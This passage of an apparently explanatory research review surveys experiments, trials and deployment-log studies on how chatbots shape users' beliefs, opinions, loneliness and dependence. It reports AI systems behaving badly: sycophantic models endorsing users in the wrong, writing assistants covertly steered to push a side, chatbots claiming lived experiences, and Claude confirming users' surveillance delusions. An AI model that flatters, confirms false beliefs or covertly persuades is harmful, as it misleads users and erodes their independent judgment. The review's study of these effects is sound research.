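| People | Another person | 11.3% | No significant rise (51.5% on average) | No significant rise (51.5% on average) |

When participants disagreed with a source they believed was an AI, they changed their answer about a third of the time, whether or not the source was an AI. They acquired the full bias only when the answers came from an AI and they believed that they did. Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from a source that seems better at the task.

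The paper describes a snowball effect, but the experiment covers only one cycle of the feedback loop, because the researchers didn't train a second network on the third round's answers. Participants' bias may also have been close to its limit. By the last block they had moved about three-quarters of the way from their starting point to the AI's rate of 65%, and people who learn only from an AI have no reason to go past its rate. The task also made people easy to influence, since anyone who sees 12 faces for half a second is partly guessing.

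A further experiment, with 100 people, used pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, about 44% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, each of a different race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a comparison group looked at abstract patterns, and both groups did the task again. The first group chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% after. The comparison group went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by 7 percentage points (d = 0.46), with a plausible range of 1 to 13.

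Each portrait of a white male manager is unobjectionable on its own, so the effect on people comes from the portraits taken together. But abstract patterns are a weak comparison because they don't bring financial managers to mind. A group that saw portraits matching the actual race and gender mix of managers would have shown how much of the change came from the generator's exaggeration of the share who are white men.

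### Writing assistants that take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society when it helped one group and bad when it helped the other.

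People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the favourable-assistant group said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions the other way (d = 0.19). Because the two assistants had opposite effects, having an assistant can't by itself explain the result.

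Laziness is another possible explanation, since participants were paid and spent only about six minutes on the task. It accounts for some of the effect on the writing, which was strongest among people who finished quickly. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Posts by those who spent four to six minutes writing still leaned toward the assistant's side (d = 0.34, compared with 0.5 overall).

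Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Independent raters found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side. Participants had, in effect, evaluated each suggestion individually, but only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed said its suggestions were unbalanced.

Participants' memories of their earlier opinions were also unreliable. At the end of the experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked people what they had thought about social media before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions about equal, but the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations. People who misremember their old opinions this way will underestimate how much their opinions have changed, so asking users in a survey whether a chatbot has changed their minds could miss much of the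 change.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two further experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that in the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. An assistant that favoured testing shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing without help. The list had a weaker effect, so new information doesn't seem to fully explain the shift.

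Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assisted writers who accepted none of the suggestions. These people chose to ignore the assistant, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. In the earlier experiment, however, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out less favourable to testing than average, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

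The second experiment solved the problem of memory by measuring opinions weeks before the writing task. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the assistant's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants' opinions moved toward the assistant's position, except in the control group, where they didn't change.

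In this experiment, the researchers also warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, which surprised them because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might need to see a warning alongside each biased suggestion.

The result is good evidence that a general warning doesn't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that it does nothing. If the researchers divided participants equally among a control group, an unwarned group and the two warned groups, each had about 274 people. A comparison of two groups that size has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations, but the whole shift in the 2023 experiment was about 0.2. Measuring opinions in advance makes the comparison more sensitive, but it could still have missed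 a warning's effect if the warning removed a quarter of the shift.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, thinks small shifts matter because so many people use the same models. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, he says flipping an election takes only "20,000 people in Pennsylvania". To flip an election, the shifts would have to last until the vote and affect how people vote, and most of the affected users would have to get the same slant. If competing assistants leaned in different directions, their effects on the vote would partly cancel out, even though each user's opinion had moved.

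### Agreeable advice about a quarrel

A sycophantic chatbot leans toward whatever the user already thinks, so the direction of its bias varies between users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common this is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases.

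Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being in one of four such disputes and read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

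| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the warmth of the reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply was labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than they can learn about others from a short description. But an effect of one point out of seven is still large after a single conversation. It also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person, in which 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

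Neither a friendlier tone nor labelling the reply as human or AI made a significant difference to these judgments. Participants trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. Knowing about the source didn't protect people here or in the writing experiments, where warnings failed.

The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' experiment is that it compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved, and had no neutral condition. The gap of 1.04 points could mean that sycophancy made people surer they were right, that criticism made them less sure, or both. The researchers had looked for neutral replies, but found that people often interpreted them as approval. A group that thought about the conflict for the same length of time without a chatbot would have avoided this problem. Asking people how right they felt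 both before and after the chat would also have helped.

It's also unclear how often the sycophantic chatbot was wrong. In the imagined disputes, its responses can be compared with the forum's verdict, but that reflects the views of only one online community. In the live chats, nobody outside the quarrel knew who was to blame. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the chatbot may have helped them by making them less willing to give in. The experiment provides stronger evidence that people's judgment followed the chatbot's attitude, which the researchers had fixed in advance without knowing anything about the case.

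### When a change of belief is an improvement

People can pick up an AI's accuracy through the same process by which they pick up its bias. Glickman and Sharot had 120 people watch moving dots and estimate the percentage moving from left to right. Each person did 30 trials alone, then 30 with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points and one made large random errors. People gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it.

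With the biased algorithm, participants' estimates went from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The researchers then gave each algorithm to a separate group of 50 people for five blocks. Bias increased by about 1 point per block with the biased algorithm, and error fell by about 0.8 points per block with the accurate one. Relative to how much people varied, the two algorithms were equally influential, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

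Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI outside the laboratory durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. If researchers counted every change of opinion as harm, they would have to count this reduction as harm.

Telling improvement from harm requires a standard of accuracy, which only some of the experiments have. The question about the dots has a correct answer. The question about the share of women in an occupation also has one, but accuracy can conflict with other aims there. Kay and colleagues describe three ways to design image results: exaggerating the stereotype, matching the real proportions, or showing equal numbers of men and women. For an occupation with few women, showing equal numbers would make users' estimates less accurate but might encourage more women to consider the job. There is no agreed answer to whether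 social media is good for society. For questions like that, the stronger objection is that the assistant changed people's views without their knowledge, and it applies whichever way their views changed.

Material that challenges a stereotype can also produce the opposite bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose traits to describe men and women, first alone and then with AI-written character descriptions. Descriptions that reinforced gender stereotypes amplified people's bias. Descriptions that challenged the stereotypes reversed the bias, which did not necessarily make it more accurate.

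The effect was very large, accounting for 60% of the variation that other factors in the analysis didn't explain. But people had the AI's descriptions to guide them when they made the second set of choices, so many may simply have followed the advice. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a way to separate following from learning. Participants classify images of tissue samples with help from a biased AI and then do the same task without it. Any of the AI's typical errors that they still make are ones they have learned from it.

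### Duration, choice and dose

Because these experiments used random assignment, they are the best evidence that slanted output can change people's beliefs. They provide little evidence about how long the change lasts. Two of them took the first measurement weeks before the exposure, to keep it clean, but took the final measurement in the same session as the exposure. Only the three-day test by Guilbeault and colleagues addresses duration, and it covered only implicit bias.

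Experimenters also decide what each participant sees, whereas ordinary users choose for themselves. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were about 13% more willing to return to it than those who had talked to a critical one. If users acted on this willingness, those most receptive to flattery would get the most exposure. An experiment that gives everyone the same exposure would then underestimate the effect on them and overestimate it on people who stop using the product because flattery irritates them.

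Most of these experiments also compare a strong dose with none. Released models are usually much less slanted than one that writes 86% of its sentences on one side. If the effect is proportional to the slant, a model with a tenth of the slant of the assistant tested by Jakesch and colleagues would shift opinions by about 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that directly would take about 39,000 people per group. The practical alternative is to test stronger doses and extrapolate downwards, which requires knowing how the effect changes with the dose.

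Comparing two groups can't show how the effect changes with the number of messages. Suppose that people who read 40 slanted messages end up 4 points away from people who read none. Each message may have added 0.1 points, in which case 400 messages might add 40. The first ten may have produced the whole effect, so that 400 would add no more than 40 did. Or the messages may have had no effect until the thirtieth, and a shorter experiment would have found nothing. These possibilities have very different implications for someone who uses a chatbot every day.

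A dose-response experiment randomly assigns people to several levels of exposure. The closest existing results are the block-by-block increases that Glickman and Sharot found, but they measured the same people at successive times. Practice and fatigue also differ between earlier and later blocks, and random assignment to different doses would rule out those differences.

The intermediate groups make the experiment more expensive. Suppose the doses are 0, 1, 2 and 3 units, and N people take part. If the true relationship is a straight line and individual answers vary around it with standard deviation s, the standard error of the estimated slope is

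s / √[sum over all participants of (dose − average dose)²].

If N people are split equally between 0 and 3 units, each person is 1.5 units from the average dose, and the squared distances from the average sum to 2.25N. If they are split equally among all four doses, the sum is 1.25N. The four-dose experiment therefore needs 1.8 times as many people to estimate the slope with the same precision, but it can show whether the response changes linearly with dose, which a two-dose experiment can't.

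Researchers would also have to decide what to count as the dose. They could show everyone 60 messages, of which 0, 20, 40 or 60 are slanted. This keeps the amount of reading equal and would help predict the effect of a model with a mild slant. To study repetition, they could instead give some people 20 slanted messages and others 60, and fill the remaining time with unrelated reading. Testing every group again a week later would show whether larger doses also have longer-lasting effects.

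## Trials and panels that follow the same people over time

Some researchers have followed people for days, weeks or a year to see whether effects last or build up. They can use three designs.

- They can assign people to use AI and choose at random which version each person gets. This estimates the effect of one version compared with another, or with no AI if one group does something else instead.
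- They can assign existing users to stop. This estimates what changes when people who have built AI into their lives lose it for a while.
- They can run a panel, which follows ordinary use for longer but doesn't establish that use causes later outcomes.

Giving up a chatbot doesn't necessarily undo the effects of using it. Someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years may have lost the habit of asking colleagues for help, and two weeks without the chatbot may not bring that habit back.

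### Assigning people to use a chatbot

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, an early large trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot.

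This appears to be the trial that Li and colleagues cite, in which people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Participants' average daily use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

The trial's randomized comparisons are also less clear than they look. Li and colleagues describe them as showing no significant effect, but in the 2025 paper people using either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people using text, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. That adjustment is risky because it compares people who talked for equal times, and talking time depended partly on the format. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so someone who chose five minutes with the voice would probably have chosen less with text. The adjustment therefore matches less talkative voice users with more talkative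 text users. If talkative people were becoming lonelier for other reasons, the voice would look beneficial even if it did nothing.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study with OpenAI that has the same number of participants and the same three kinds of topic. It is apparently the same trial, so it doesn't count as separate evidence. People's preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The paper also reports two single-session experiments in which people said whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose an AI the next time, even if they had wanted a human.

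*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied a chatbot's behaviour in finer steps. The researchers used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a Llama model's internal activity, to control how much the model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. At one extreme it was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have lived experiences. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with the chatbot at one of five strengths, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

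This is close to the dose-response design that most laboratory studies lack. Attachment to the chatbot and interest in future AI companionship peaked at a strength of 0.5 and were lower at the maximum of 1. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, closer to the peak than to either extreme.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Their sadness when conversations ended rose over the month and averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. A single-session test would have overstated the chatbot's appeal and largely missed the growing attachment.

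None of this measurably affected people's health. The difference in emotional health between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04, with a range of −0.02 to 0.10. These results rule out all but very small average effects over a month. However, people assigned to emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

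A null result from a small trial is much weaker evidence. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for ten minutes a day for 21 days. They found no significant effect on social health or relationships. The word-game group provided a comparison without AI, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. But with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison has 80% power only for differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Adjusting for people's earlier scores would increase the power, but the trial could still have missed a modest effect.

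### Sycophancy and personalisation over repeated sessions

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot for the study. The neutral chatbot provided a comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked when they tested how sycophantic chatbots affect people's quarrels.

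People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one. Their certainty also didn't grow over the three weeks. Criticism may therefore explain some of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found in how right people felt.

The sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their real social interactions compared with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). The researchers had listed this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it. They found no significant effect on time spent with other people, how well participants felt others understood them, or intellectual humility, for which the estimate was almost zero (d = 0.01).

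In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot influences people more when it has personal information about them. They had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The chatbot had no personal information for one group, summaries of the earlier sessions for another, and a profile based on a long questionnaire for a third.

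In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more competent and useful. Most of the change came with repeated exposure, and personalisation made no significant difference to how fast closeness grew. However, people whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile ended up more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people without personalisation (d = 0.29).

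The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, so the null results don't rule out smaller effects. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session without personalisation and by about 0.03 points more per session with memory. The plausible range for that difference is roughly −0.03 to 0.09, so memory could have increased the growth rate by more than half.

Every group used AI, so there is no group without it to compare the rise over sessions against. People may have warmed to the study itself or got used to the questions. The analysis also covers only people who finished all five sessions, and those who disliked the chatbot were probably more likely to leave.

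Most participants in such trials also use AI elsewhere. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of it had become more like their views of their own companions. Participants' views of a trial's chatbot may therefore partly reflect years of experience with another one.

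### Assigning users to stop

Researchers have learned a lot about social media by having people give up Facebook or Instagram for a while. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to AI with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most of them mainly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for 14 days in one group and for one day in the control group. The control group's one-day block was meant to make the two groups' expectations and dropout rates more similar.

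Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. People in the 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support, and they didn't work significantly more or less. Two weeks after the blocking ended, their loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Blocking had no significant effect on emotional state or broader wellbeing at either point.

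Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges between people. Some participants said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If this explanation is right, the harm is diffuse and hard to detect in any single answer. A reviewer reading a chatbot's good recipe would find no fault in it and couldn't tell that it had replaced a call to a relative. But 42% of the comments on social life from the 14-day group described little or no change, and the researchers' statistical tests of the explanation were exploratory.

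The estimates are imprecise. Their p-values imply plausible ranges of about 0.01 to 0.19 during the two weeks and 0.03 to 0.30 at the follow-up, so the second estimate isn't evidence that the effect grew. At the follow-up, the 14-day group still reported using AI less than the control group did, so not everyone's habits had returned to normal. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, and the null results for mood and wellbeing don't rule out effects as small as the one on loneliness.

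Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel closer to other people. All of them had agreed in advance to go without AI for $40 a week. People who depend on AI most may have refused, and the effect on them could be larger or smaller.

Asking people to stop using a chatbot works well for detecting effects that fade quickly, but poorly for those that last. Suppose someone's belief drift has levelled off, and without the chatbot a tenth of what remains fades each day. After 14 days, 1 − 0.9^14, or 77%, has gone, and a comparison with people who kept using the chatbot would reveal most of the effect. If only 0.5% fades each day, just 7% has gone after two weeks, and the trial would probably find nothing even though most of the change in belief remains.

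### When loneliness leads to chatbot use

Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely. Lonely people often want someone to talk to, so 40% of them become heavy users, compared with 15% of everyone else. That makes 200 heavy users, of whom 80 are lonely, and 800 other people, of whom 120 are lonely. A survey would find that 40% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 15% of the rest, even though chatbots made nobody lonelier.

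A panel can improve on this by comparing people who were equally lonely at the start:

L₂ = a × L₁ + b × U₁ + error,

where L is loneliness, U is chatbot use, and the small numbers mark the first and second surveys. If b is positive, heavy users became lonelier than other people with the same starting score. A matching equation tests whether earlier loneliness predicts later use.

The method is only as reliable as the starting score. Suppose nobody's loneliness changes, but each survey misses 30% of lonely people at random. Suppose also that among people the first survey records as not lonely, 17% of heavy users are in fact lonely, compared with 5% of the rest. The second survey will then record about 12% of these heavy users as newly lonely, but only 3.5% of the others, so heavy use will seem to have come before loneliness.

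*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, reports on a year-long panel of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. They answered four surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

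Answers to a single question are usually noisier than scores on a long scale, so the kind of error in the invented example could partly explain the first result. A very stable measure, though, may be slow to register a real change. Folk and Dunn think loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other, but they call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. They reached 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for initial wellbeing and later use, they found no significant direct link between more intensive use at the start and later wellbeing (−0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.51).

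They did find a small indirect link, also of −0.03. People who used the service intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive users at that point had lower wellbeing. But that later use and wellbeing were measured in the same survey, so the link between them could mean that unhappy people turn to chatbots. The same objection applies to the finding that intensive users spent less time with people in person. The title's phrase "predicts lower well-being" is accurate for the indirect link, but the study doesn't establish that companion chatbots lowered anyone's wellbeing.

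### How dropouts can create or hide an effect

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start of a trial, but attrition can undo this. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the 14-day group and 74% of the control group answered the final survey. The 14-day group had the harder task, but more of them may have stayed because they could earn a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 in the control group.

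The table gives two invented cases with 300 people in each group and about the same dropout rates.

| | Lonely at the end, everyone | Lonely at the end, those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1: 14-day group | 100 of 300 (33%) | 68 of 258 (26%) |
| Case 1: control group | 100 of 300 (33%) | 74 of 222 (33%) |
| Case 2: 14-day group | 80 of 300 (27%) | 69 of 258 (27%) |
| Case 2: control group | 100 of 300 (33%) | 59 of 222 (27%) |

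In case 1, stopping has no effect on loneliness, but most of those who leave the 14-day group are lonely people who miss their chatbot. Loneliness therefore appears to be 7 percentage points lower in that group, or about 0.15 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect Zhao and colleagues found. In case 2, stopping does reduce loneliness, but so many lonely people leave the control group that the difference no longer shows up in the results.

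Zhao and colleagues used every survey that each person answered, assuming that a person's chance of leaving depended only on information already collected. They also ran an analysis that gave extra weight to people who resembled the dropouts, and it produced similar estimates. These methods help if people who were lonely at the start are more likely to leave, but they can't correct for people who leave because their loneliness changed after their last survey.

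Economists sometimes calculate a worst case instead. They remove the surplus from the group that kept more people. Here, the gap of 12 percentage points means removing 13.5% of those who finished in the 14-day group. They assume first that these were the loneliest people and then that they were the least lonely. If loneliness follows a normal curve, this moves the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations in either direction, enough to reverse an effect of 0.10, though such extreme dropout is unlikely.

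Other trials kept more people or lost them more evenly across groups. Akbulut and colleagues lost just under 10% of participants after the first session, with no significant difference between the groups, and 89% completed the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. Equal dropout rates are reassuring, but people can still leave each group for different reasons.

The Character.AI panel lost 63% of its participants. If 30% of the 439 who returned had low wellbeing, the share among all 1,182 could be anywhere from 11% to 74%, depending on how many of those who didn't return also had low wellbeing. When Zhang and colleagues analysed use, they applied a statistical correction for selective dropout, which suggested that those who returned tended to be more engaged with chatbots than similar people who didn't. Such corrections depend on assumptions about the missing people that nobody can check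 without finding them.

### What long trials have found about beliefs

Most of these studies measured wellbeing, social life or attitudes toward the chatbot. Few measured people's beliefs about other subjects, so there is much less evidence on long-run belief drift than on loneliness.

Kirk and colleagues asked people whether they thought AI systems were conscious. After a month, people with relationship-seeking versions rated this 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than people with relationship-avoiding versions. In a separate study of single conversations, the difference was 0.9 points and not significant. This suggests that some beliefs shift only with repetition. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other, and people in the single-conversation study took the final survey a month later, when a brief effect could have faded.

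Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a longer trial on political beliefs, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to add a sentence or two against the user's existing view on universal basic income (regular, unconditional payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others used the chatbot without this instruction, and 632 of them were assigned to have one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

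| Treatment | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Plausible range | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 21 percentage points |

The researchers had measured each person's opinion six times beforehand, which gave the comparison 80% power to detect a shift of about 0.05, so low statistical power doesn't explain the small effect of hidden persuasion. Attrition is also unlikely to explain it, since 81% of every group answered the final survey and those who answered were similar across groups.

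Exposure explains part of it. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people with the hidden instruction never encountered the topic. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to the platform to create more openings. The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected opinions only through those arguments, the average effect on the people it reached was

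0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation, so a passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up, perhaps partly because it faded. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 standard deviations among people who'd had a conversation with an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who'd had one in the week before it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the groups depend on what people chose to talk about.

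A side experiment gives a better idea of how quickly effects fade. Before the main trial, the researchers had participants discuss social media with either a favourable or a balanced chatbot. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. At that rate, an effect would halve in about four weeks, but both figures are uncertain and the true rate could be much faster or slower. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey people again four weeks after the main trial, but dropped the survey because the first effect was so small. The trial therefore can't show how long the large effect of the open conversation lasted.

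Other evidence on whether effects last is mixed. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that a single conversation with a chatbot that defied partisan expectations had short-term effects, which were gone by a follow-up more than two weeks later. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand found lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from chatbots, because persuasive conversations rarely arise in ordinary use. This is convincing for a single policy that users seldom mention, but less so for a slant that can affect almost any answer. A sycophantic chatbot can agree with its user in ordinary conversations about work, family or politics. None of these trials followed the effect of such agreement on political or factual beliefs for even eight weeks.

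## Conversation logs from deployed chatbots

Deployment logs record how people use chatbots outside experiments, but they also contain details of people's illnesses, quarrels and business secrets. Letting researchers browse the logs would seriously invade users' privacy, and there are far too many messages for people to read. Companies therefore use language models to read the logs and show researchers only the results.

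### How Clio summarises conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic uses for conversations with Claude. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. An algorithm turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
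3. Another model reads a sample of answers from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. The system drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To check its accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations change subject more often than artificial ones, so Clio may be less accurate on them.

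An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private medical details from a local copy of Clio that they ran on artificial patients' chats.

Clustering conversations can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them.

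That harm came from the users' behaviour. A slant in the model's own answers is harder to find with Clio, which groups conversations by topic. If Claude suggested lower salaries to women, their requests for salary advice would sit in the same ordinary-looking cluster as men's. An analyst would have to suspect the slant, have a model record each user's apparent gender and the suggested salary, and compare the averages. Those averages could also differ because women and men would be asking about different jobs, a problem that counterfactual pairs avoid.

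### Three kinds of disempowerment potential

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study disempowerment. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because transcripts seldom show a person's values, the researchers rated each conversation's potential to cause these distortions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

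| Potential for | What a severe rating means | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.018% |

The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. That left about 110,000, or 7.35%, for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 to rate.

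Reality distortion potential was the most common of the three at the severe level, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis.

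Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and under 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor estimate for people who use Claude mainly to discuss their personal lives.

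In cases of reality distortion, Claude usually confirmed something the user already believed and rarely invented something outright. Some users described ordinary events as proof that they were under surveillance, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Anyone reading such a reply would recognise the fault, so this harm is rare.

Some of the action distortion seems more spread out across exchanges. In one cluster, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest, sent its text more or less unchanged and came back for the next message, over 50 to 100 exchanges. The concern is that users wrote none of these messages themselves, even though many may have been good.

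### How far to trust the ratings

To validate the grader, a person rated 50 conversations on the three kinds of potential and on four related conditions, such as vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI. Opus matched the person exactly on 74% of the 350 ratings and was within one level on 96%.

This is good agreement for such a subjective task, but it provides little support for a figure as small as 0.076%. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for reality distortion to 1% of the 110,000 conversations it read, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms, nearly as many as all the severe cases it reported. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate. Even if the check found no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

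The published margin of error doesn't account for this problem. It reflects only random sampling error, which is tiny with 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not high-precision estimates.

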